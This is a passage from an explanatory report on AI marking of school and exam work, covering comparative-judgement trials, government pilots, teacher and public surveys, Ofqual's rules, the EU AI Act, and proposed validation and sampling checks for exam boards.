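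Unlike the Rasch model used to study markers, this formula has no term for severity. Harshness cancels out because a judge who thinks both scripts are poor still has to choose one. But if all the judges prefer long essays, that preference stays in the results, and the scale will be very reliable even though it measures length.

Ofqual's 2017 reliability studies found that comparing pairs of scripts was as reliable as traditional marking and much quicker than double marking, as Schools Week reported. The exam board AQA still considered this method impractical for large exams. According to AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, GCSE English Language alone produced more than a million scripts in 2019. If each script appeared in 20 comparisons, judges would have to make ten million decisions.

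AI judges remove most of that work. No More Marking first asked a language model to mark with a rubric, but its article *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports "big and inexplicable errors". Those marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same students' results on another writing assessment. Human comparative judgement routinely reached 0.7 or more, according to No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects*.

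### A year of AI judges

The company recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions and teachers 10%, which it says is enough for teachers to see every script twice. These are three of its 2025 assessments:

| Assessment | Size | AI agreement with teachers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, non-fiction writing, Year 7 | 5,251 pupils, 44 schools | 81% of 3,640 |
| Writing, Years 7 to 9 | About 70,000 scripts, 177 schools | 83% of 133,983 |
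| History | Just over 4,000 pupils, 25 schools | 77% |

Two people typically agree about 85% of the time on creative writing, by the company's figures.

No More Marking uses the word "agreement" in an unusual way. It told a reader that it combines all the choices, mostly the AI's, into a scale, and counts a teacher's choice as agreement if the script the teacher preferred ended up higher on that scale. The scale should be less erratic than a single AI decision because it averages many decisions, and it also includes the teachers' own choices. The comparison with the human figure of 85% is fair only if the company calculated that figure in the same way.

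Most disagreements in the largest assessment were over scripts with similar scores. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that, on a scale of about 300 to 700 points, half of the 22,913 disagreements were over scripts no more than 15 points apart, and 90% were over scripts no more than 45 points apart. Only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points.

It is harder to say how good 83% is, because guessing would give 50% and a crude rule might do much better. Kucia and colleagues found that word count correlated at 0.71 with human marks on one set of essays described earlier. If length and marks were both normally distributed, a program that always picked the longer of two such essays would agree with the human ranking for about 75% of pairs. Those were different essays by different students, but the example shows why No More Marking should also publish the rate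 of agreement with human judges that length alone would achieve.

In April 2026, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, reviewed the first year in *The black box of AI assessment*. They report that AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, but add that the same would be true of an AI that measured only essay length, so they look for other evidence of validity. Teachers mostly agree with the AI, its scores rise with age in the expected curve, and they correlate with pupils' earlier results about as well as human-judged scores do.

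In a Year 3 assessment, almost half of the schools chose AI judges. Both the AI and human groups averaged 493 points, but the standard deviation was 39 in the AI group and 46 in the human group. The company doesn't know why the AI group's spread was narrower. Less random error would narrow it, but so would a failure to recognise very good and very weak writing. The schools chose their own group, so the pupils in the two groups may also have differed.

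Christodoulou reads the biggest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own product. A panel that didn't know which choice was the AI's would be more convincing.

The review lists several unsolved problems. The AI performs poorly on responses unlike its training data, nobody has compared its writing scores with outside tests of reading or mathematics, and teaching may change once pupils know that an AI is judging them. Christodoulou has found no systematic way to trick the AI, but formal attempts are still to come. The company regards the two human readings as a safeguard. But two comparisons out of 20 can't move a score far, so the safeguard works only if the teacher reports the problem and someone acts on it.

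One school also reported transcription problems in a comment on No More Marking's blog, and said they were probably worst with the youngest writers. It planned to limit AI to half the decisions for those pupils, partly because its teachers had been seeing too little of their pupils' writing.

The April review ends with an invitation to a sales webinar and 30 free credits, which is a reason to want outside replication. But the company also publishes results that don't favour it, including the lower agreement in history. It warns in *AI assessments for KS3 English Literature* that AI can be "quite brittle" and that success with writing doesn't guarantee success with literature.

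### Double Marker

A comparative scale ranks pupils but can't show how many marks out of 40 the best script deserves. Schools need such marks for mock GCSEs, the practice papers that pupils sit before the real exams. In June and July 2026, No More Marking tried a system called Double Marker on Year 10 English mocks at 14 secondary schools. No More Marking describes how it works:

1. AI judges compare the scripts within each school and place them on a scale, for example from 0 to 40.
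2. The company takes 20% of the scripts from every school and compares them with one another, which puts all the schools on a common scale.
3. Teachers mark a sample of answers with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks. Each teacher marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts.
4. Software adjusts the AI's marks to bring them as close as possible to the teachers' marks and remove any overall harshness or generosity.
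5. If a teacher's mark is very different from the AI's, the software flags it, and a senior marker makes the final decision.

Schools got marks and feedback within two weeks. The company says it was "delighted" with how well the two scales aligned and that heads of department found the marks accurate, but it gives no agreement figures. Even close agreement on the sampled answers would prove little, because the software adjusted the AI's marks to fit the teachers' marks on those answers. A fair test would compare the AI's marks with teachers' marks that were not used in the adjustment.

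The blind marking in step 3 is a strength, as it was in Texas. However, most pupils' marks still depend on the AI's ranking, and a sample this small will miss many individual errors. That is more tolerable in a mock than in the real exam, where Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker. No More Marking's guide to *Double Marker* says that 50 schools signed up for a second round in autumn 2026 and that a third would follow in January.

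No More Marking claims that Double Marker cuts marking work by about 90%. Its website gives a saving of 95% for its ordinary service, but that figure is calculated from assumptions. It assumes that 30 essays take two hours to mark with a rubric and one hour to compare, then counts only 10% of that hour and leaves out scanning. In the Double Marker pilot, one school printed and scanned the booklets for about 240 pupils within a couple of hours.

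### Government systems in Singapore and New Zealand

Singapore's education ministry built its own tool, Markly, mainly for feedback on drafts. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, The Straits Times, 2026) reports that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it, and that some secondary schools are also trying it for English, history and social studies. A teacher marks three to five scripts in detail so that Markly can imitate the teacher's marking style, then reviews, edits or rejects its suggestions before students see them.

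The reported time saving is an estimate by one teacher in the pilot. Ghazali Abdul Wahab of Canberra Secondary School said that six rounds of feedback took three weeks with Markly but would take "practically a whole term" by hand. Few teachers would attempt six rounds by hand, so the benefit may be more feedback rather than fewer working hours. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off and grades the final work without AI. The ministry was still assessing the pilot in September 2026.

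New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, uses a machine to mark the writing part of its national literacy assessment. NZQA has an interest in the system's success, but it had the research organisation NZCER review the results. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports that in the first round of 2026, the machine gave the same mark as a person on 79.6% of rubric elements, with an average QWK of 0.763, and 84.5% of its total scores were within one point of the human score. In the published review (2026), NZCER found no substantial differences in agreement by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group.

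### What teachers use AI for

The widest survey is TALIS, which surveyed 280,000 teachers and principals in 55 education systems in 2024, according to the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024*. Marking was among the least common uses of AI. Euronews (2025) reported that 26% of teachers who used AI used it to assess or mark work, while 31% used it to write feedback for students or messages to parents.

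| | Teachers who use AI | AI users who assess or mark with it | All teachers who assess or mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International average | 36% | 26% | About 9% |
| South Korea | 43% | 31% | About 13% |
| France | 14% | 24% | About 3% |

In New Zealand only 14% of AI users marked with it, although School News warns that the response rate there was low.

In the United States, 16% of teachers used AI for grading at least once a month in the 2024–25 school year, compared with 37% who used it to prepare lessons, according to a Gallup poll for the Walton Family Foundation (2025). Of the teachers who used AI, 57% said it improved the quality of their "grading and student feedback". Because that wording combines two uses, a teacher who valued the comments but ignored the marks might still have agreed. The teachers were also rating their own work, and nobody compared their marks with a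 second marker's. The poll is good evidence that many teachers accept AI's help, but not that the marks are accurate.

These figures also don't separate teachers who tell students about the AI from those who don't. Many teachers may have no rule to follow. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026, 18% had received any formal guidance on AI use from administrators (Malek Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Nearly 60% had no guidance at all on using AI to grade or give feedback, according to K-12 Dive.

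A British poll casts some doubt on the larger claims about saving time. YouGov asked 1,033 UK teachers about AI in a survey published in August 2026 by Bett, an education technology trade show. *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that among those who used AI, 51% said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours and 55% worked the same hours. About one in ten said it had increased their workload, according to *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026). The questions covered every use of AI, so the saving from marking alone could be larger or smaller.

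### What students and the public accept

The British public is more comfortable with AI doing teachers' paperwork than their marking. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 UK adults, 59% supported teachers using AI for administrative tasks, but 27% supported using it to mark coursework and 62% opposed this, according to Tes' *Most adults are against teachers using AI to mark coursework* (2025). Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which runs the exam board OCR, paid for the poll. The result doesn't show whether people would object to AI that only checks a teacher's marks.

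OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports on focus groups with students and staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, the universities in the psychology study. Participants did not support AI as the sole marker, and some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. Participants tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers but found inconsistency less acceptable in a machine.

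Their views on feedback were more mixed. The models wrote three to eight times as much as human markers, which some participants liked and others did not. When the comments were the same length, participants found it hard to tell which AI had written. Their objection therefore seems to be less about the quality of the comments than about whether a teacher has read the work. Focus groups are small and attract people who already have opinions on the subject, so they are more useful for learning students' reasons than for estimating how many hold each view.

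If students can't recognise AI feedback, they will seldom detect undeclared use, and they may suspect teachers who wrote the feedback themselves. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) warns universities about damage to their reputation, citing studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students distrusted AI grading.

### The academic-judgement argument

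Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking may also make it easier for students to challenge their marks. In England and Wales, students can take complaints about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the law bars it from considering academic judgement, so a student can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 58.

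The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Dickinson argues that academic judgement is therefore protected from challenge only if an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't dispute that view but can dispute whether an expert formed one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact.

In a case that the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detection tool's result. Dickinson points out that once a university admits that AI is part of its marking, the marker can no longer give the same account.

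Dickinson doubts the usual argument that the judgement remains human because an academic checks and approves every mark. Dickinson argues that people tend to accept a number they have already seen, and cites an experiment published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece student work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten, which they attributed to either a colleague or an AI. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if they thought an AI had given the original. When it was too generous, they corrected it equally well whether they thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

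This is much better evidence of automation bias than the Brussels trial, because the researchers knew the right mark. Since teachers in both groups saw a wrong mark, the experiment measures only the extra deference to AI. The direction of the bias is worrying, given how harshly several models marked the Brazilian essays.

Dickinson's argument is strongest when the AI marks first and a busy academic approves the result. Carefully reviewing every script would answer the argument but save little or no time. The argument is much weaker if the academic marks first, without seeing the AI's mark, and the university uses the AI only to find marks that need a second look, because an expert has then clearly formed a view. Even a student who won such a case would probably get a new human mark, which might be no higher than the original.

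## Validation and legal rules before high-stakes use

Dickinson's argument depends on whether an expert has formed a view of the student's work, and England's exam rules depend on much the same thing. The European Union allows machines to mark, but from December 2027 it will place legal duties on the organisations that supply and use them. Testing experts have also written guidance, which has no legal force.

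### Ofqual's rules

In September 2023, Ofqual told the roughly 240 awarding organisations it regulates, including the exam boards, that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work breaks its rules. These organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, Ofqual's rules require an assessor to be a person. The ban also covers work that a school or college marks itself.

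Some marking programs fall outside the ban because Ofqual's 2024 policy uses the term AI only for systems that can go beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a person. A program that follows a rule written by examiners, such as giving a mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen", cannot do either of these things.

Ofqual said it imposed the ban because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions and because it wanted to guard against bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. Better evidence could ease the worries about bias and inaccuracy, but Ofqual would still have to change its rules before a machine could mark alone, even if the machine marked more accurately than any examiner.

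Williamson points out that exam boards must take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer, but that nobody can tell by inspecting a language model whether it used the second half of an essay. A board could replace the second halves of some essays with nonsense and check whether the marks fall, but this would be evidence only about the kinds of essay it tested.

It is less clear how much human involvement would satisfy Ofqual. The Texas system would surely fail, because the engine alone marks most answers. Williamson writes that using AI as the primary marker would also break the rules, but leaves open whether experts who only monitor the statistics of machine marks would provide enough oversight.

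Ofqual encourages exam boards to use AI to check human marking and to train examiners. Williamson adds that when AI checks examiners' marks, the board has to monitor whether it flags some groups' answers more often than others'.

Ofqual published a new version of its AI policy on 16 July 2026. It said its "regulatory approach remains the same" in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice republished by BATOD, a British association of teachers of deaf children. Ofqual still does not allow AI to be the sole marker. The new version mainly changes the emphasis. It describes AI as a way to improve efficiency and promote growth as well as a source of risk, and the business secretary has joined the ministers who asked for the policy.

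Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, took a similar position in a speech prepared for an education festival in early July. He accepted that AI can cut costs and increase accuracy in the exam system, but called it "not actually as good as you might think" at marking (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

### Why agreement with human marks is not enough

Williamson argues that if an exam board's only evidence is that a machine's marks agree with examiners' marks, the board can claim only that the machine predicts examiners' marks, not that it bases its marks on the same qualities. Its predictions can also fail when students, teaching or questions change.

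Two examiners disagree mostly because of their individual quirks, but a machine and an examiner may disagree because of the examiner's quirks, a consistent fault in the machine, or both. Suppose two examiners give the same mark to 85% of answers, and a machine matches an examiner on 85% too. The mismatches caused by the machine might still fall mostly on one group of students.

Some of Ofqual's concerns go beyond accuracy. Many examiners are teachers who use what they learn from marking in their classrooms. If machines replaced them, fewer people would be able to spot a machine's mistakes or take over when it failed. A machine trained on one year's marks might also keep applying that year's standard after the subject had changed. In an article for Tes, Ofqual argued that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work. However good its statistics were, a board could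 answer that objection only by persuading the public.

### The case for more machine marking

The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose field includes companies that sell exam technology, wants faster progress. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, it points out that examiners get tired, mark inconsistently and drift from the standard. Exam boards use double marking and moderation because of these known problems.

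The association cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of answers. People marked the answers on which the AI had low confidence. The association doesn't name the project or describe the questions, so the figure is hard to interpret. If most questions were worth one mark and most students got them right, 91% agreement could be poor. The argument about human markers has much better support. In Texas, for example, two people who read the same essay often gave it different marks.

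Williamson cites Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who argue that it is a double standard to demand full explanations from machines when people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Maclure (2021) replies that people don't make important decisions in isolation. Courts have procedures designed to limit the effects of one judge's biases, and exam boards have standardisation, seeding and reviews.

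Maclure's reply is a good reason not to compare a machine with a lone examiner. But an exam board can also build checks around a machine, including some that no examiner would accept, such as re-marking the same thousand answers every week. The fair comparison is between the whole marking process with the machine and the whole process without it.

That comparison has to include how errors add up across questions. Suppose an exam has 25 questions, a different examiner marks each one, and the examiners' severity varies independently with an SD of 0.3 marks. Their harshness and generosity partly cancel, so the effect on a student's total has an SD of 1.5 marks. If one machine marks every question 0.3 marks too harshly, the student loses 7.5 marks. Moving the grade boundaries would offset much of that loss only if the machine was equally harsh on every student.

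The unreliability of human markers is therefore a strong reason to add a machine as an independent check, but a weaker reason to let it mark alone. Automatic marking may also save less than it appears to. Williamson quotes ETS researchers who found that a ready-made language model takes little effort to run but a lot of time and money to validate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk (list copied at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* says this is because such systems "may determine the educational and professional course of a person's life". But the entry sets no minimum level of stakes, so software that marks a weekly quiz may be high-risk too.

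Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures chosen in advance | Provider |
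| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine the data for bias | Provider |
| Records | Write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and keep the logs for at least six months | Provider; the deployer must also keep any logs it controls |
| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Provider |
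| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Provider |
| Human oversight | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to intervene | Deployer |

Under the EU AI Act, an exam board that buys a marking engine is normally a deployer, and the company that built the engine is the provider. A board that builds an engine for its own use is both. A board that adapts a general chatbot for marking may also become a provider, because marking is a high-risk use. The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, so it may cover an English board with candidates in Spain.

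Deployers must tell students when a high-risk system helps decide their results. Public bodies must also assess the system's likely effect on people's rights before using it. The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to guard against automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it.

The Act sets no minimum QWK or maximum error rate. The provider checks its own compliance, because systems that evaluate learning outcomes don't need approval from an outside body. A provider could therefore complete the process with weak evidence, which might go unnoticed until a regulator asked to see it.

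These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The official text of the amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. According to *High risk AI systems*, guidance from Slovenia's regulator AKOS that predates the amendment, the Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date.

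Software that only checks human markers may avoid the high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, and gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. The European Union confirmed in the amendment that the provider must still record why it thinks the exemption applies and register the system.

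The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals. EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling, so software that records each examiner's accuracy might be high-risk because it profiles examiners.

### A validation sequence

The most relevant professional guidance comes from the joint guidelines that the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers (ITC/ATP) published in 2025 and the best-practice guide that ETS published in 2022. Williamson summarises both. Under the ITC/ATP guidelines, testing organisations should explain why they are using a machine, train it on representative answers that people have marked to a high standard, evaluate its fairness as well as its accuracy, and plan for faults. Under the ETS guide, there is no universal pass mark, and each organisation should justify its own.

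The sequence below is based on this guidance and on the faults researchers found in the tests described earlier. The order and the detailed tests are proposals. The EU duties in the table apply from December 2027.

| Step | Legal duty | Professional guidance | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use and stakes | EU: document the intended purpose | ITC/ATP, ETS | Set the pass marks before testing |
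| Collect marked scripts | EU: use representative data | ITC/ATP, ETS | Mark every script twice, blind |
| Test separate groups of answers | EU: examine data for bias | ITC/ATP, ETS | Report each question type and language separately |
| Count format failures | None specific | None specific | Count every failure, including repaired ones |
| Test near grade boundaries | None specific | ETS researchers: study the effect on decisions | Add extra scripts near each boundary |
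| Fix the version | EU: document the version | None specific | Freeze the prompt and software too |
| Pilot | None specific | None specific | Run the machine beside normal human marking |
| Monitor | EU: monitor the system in use | ITC/ATP, ETS | Re-mark a blind random sample |
| Offer a human appeal | England: reviews of marking | None specific | Have a person mark the answer afresh |
| Retest after changes | EU: after a substantial modification | ETS: maintain and monitor the system | Retest after every change |

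The board first writes down exactly what the machine will do, such as checking examiners' marks on the potato question and sending any answer with a two-mark difference to a senior examiner. It then decides how much error it can accept. The usual ETS thresholds suit a machine that marks alongside a human, so a machine that marks alone needs stricter ones.

Next, two examiners mark each trial script without seeing each other's marks or the machine's, and a senior examiner settles any disagreements. The board should keep all three human marks, because the settled mark is the better target for the machine's marks and the original two show how closely examiners agree.

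The number of scripts needed depends on the smallest group the board wants to test. Suppose machine and human marks have equal spreads and correlate at 0.75 within a group. With about 190 scripts from that group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the average machine and human marks is 0.10 SDs. This is as large as the usual limit for a subgroup, so a group could pass or fail by chance. Halving the margin takes about 770 scripts.

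A board may also need to know candidates' ethnicity or disabilities to run these tests. EU law restricts the use of such data, but the 2026 amendment lets more organisations use it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary.

The trial set should include answers designed to win undeserved marks. Williamson cites research by Lottridge and colleagues (2023) in which engines built on the language model BERT were more likely than an older kind of engine to give such marks to shuffled words, off-topic essays and fluent nonsense.

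During these tests, the board counts every reply that breaks the required format, including those that software repairs. It also reports how many answers needed a second attempt or a human marker.

A random set of scripts may contain very few near a high grade boundary. If marks have an average of 50 and an SD of 15, only about 22 scripts in 1,000 will be within three marks of a boundary at 80. To test the boundary, the board should add more scripts from that range and count how many students would get a different grade from the machine than from the senior examiners.

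The board then freezes the model, prompt, rubric, settings and repair software, and runs them in a real exam session while the human marks still count. This pilot can reveal failures in scanning or data transfer that a laboratory test would miss. Students in the pilot are still writing for a person, so the board has to check after launch whether they write differently once they know a machine is marking.

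New questions are the biggest practical difficulty. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues (2023), who recommend checking a machine's accuracy on every new exam because results on old questions may not carry over. They admit that these checks require more human marking and "significantly reduces the benefits". An English exam board would have to repeat much of this work each session, while a language test that reuses the same types of task can spread it over many sessions.

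### How many scripts to check

Once the machine is marking real scripts, the board needs to know how many to re-mark. The Massachusetts fault affected about 0.19% of essays. If a board draws scripts at random, the chance of including at least one faulty script is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of scripts with the fault and n is the number checked. For a check of 300 scripts, this is 1 − 0.9981³⁰⁰, or about 43%. The board would probably miss the fault. For a 95% chance of finding it, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.9981), which is about 1,600.

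Reviewers also have to recognise the fault when they see it. A zero for a good essay is obvious, but a four that should have been a six may look like ordinary disagreement. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty marks, the board needs about twice as many scripts:

| Scripts checked | Chance of finding the fault if reviewers recognise every case | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
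| 100 | 17% | 9% |
| 300 | 43% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 95% | 78% |
| 3,200 | 99.8% | 95% |

A check that finds no faults does not rule them out. If a random sample of 300 scripts contains none, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1%, or 7,500 essays in a test with 750,000.

The formula assumes that each script in the check has the same independent chance of being faulty. This assumption is reasonable if the board draws scripts at random from the whole session, but it fails if the board checks a few complete batches or finishes checking before the fault begins.

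When faults are likely to occur in batches, a board can improve on a simple random sample by checking one essay from each batch. Suppose software processes 750,000 essays in 500 equal batches and one whole batch fails, which is 0.2% of the essays. A random check of 500 essays has a 63% chance of including at least one from the failed batch. Checking one essay from each batch also means checking 500 essays, but it is certain to include one from the failed batch.

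Rare groups of candidates need their own samples. If 2% of candidates answer in a second language and a fault affects 5% of their scripts, checking 59 randomly chosen scripts from this group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one affected script. A random sample of all candidates would need about 2,950 scripts to include 59 from the group.

Software can check all scripts, not just a sample, and flag every long answer given a zero and every large gap between a student's marks on similar questions. When a reviewer finds a fault, the board should be able to use the logs to trace every other script that went through the same process.

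### Appeals and later changes

Sampling will miss some wrong marks, so students need a way to challenge their marks. Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026) describes how schools in England can ask for a review. The reviewer looks for a marking error. If a trained examiner could reasonably have given the original mark, it stands, even if the reviewer would have given a different one.

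This rule protects one expert's judgement from being replaced by another's. If a machine gave the original mark, there is no expert judgement to protect. It would be fairer for a person to re-mark the answer without seeing the machine's mark, and for the new mark to count. However, many marks would change through ordinary disagreement between markers, which would encourage speculative appeals. A board could reduce these appeals by letting marks go down as well as up.

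The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main reasons for that decision, but it doesn't give students a right to a new mark. An explanation may help a student spot a mistake, unless it is only the model's own account of its reasoning. EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

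The Act requires a provider to repeat its compliance check after a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change in the system's purpose. A routine model update might not qualify, even if it shifts marks as much as some updates did in the ENEM audit. As a final step, a board should therefore retest after every change to the model, prompt, rubric, handwriting software or repair rules, and keep using the old version until the new one passes. If the supplier withdraws the old version mid-session, the board will need enough trained examiners to finish the marking.
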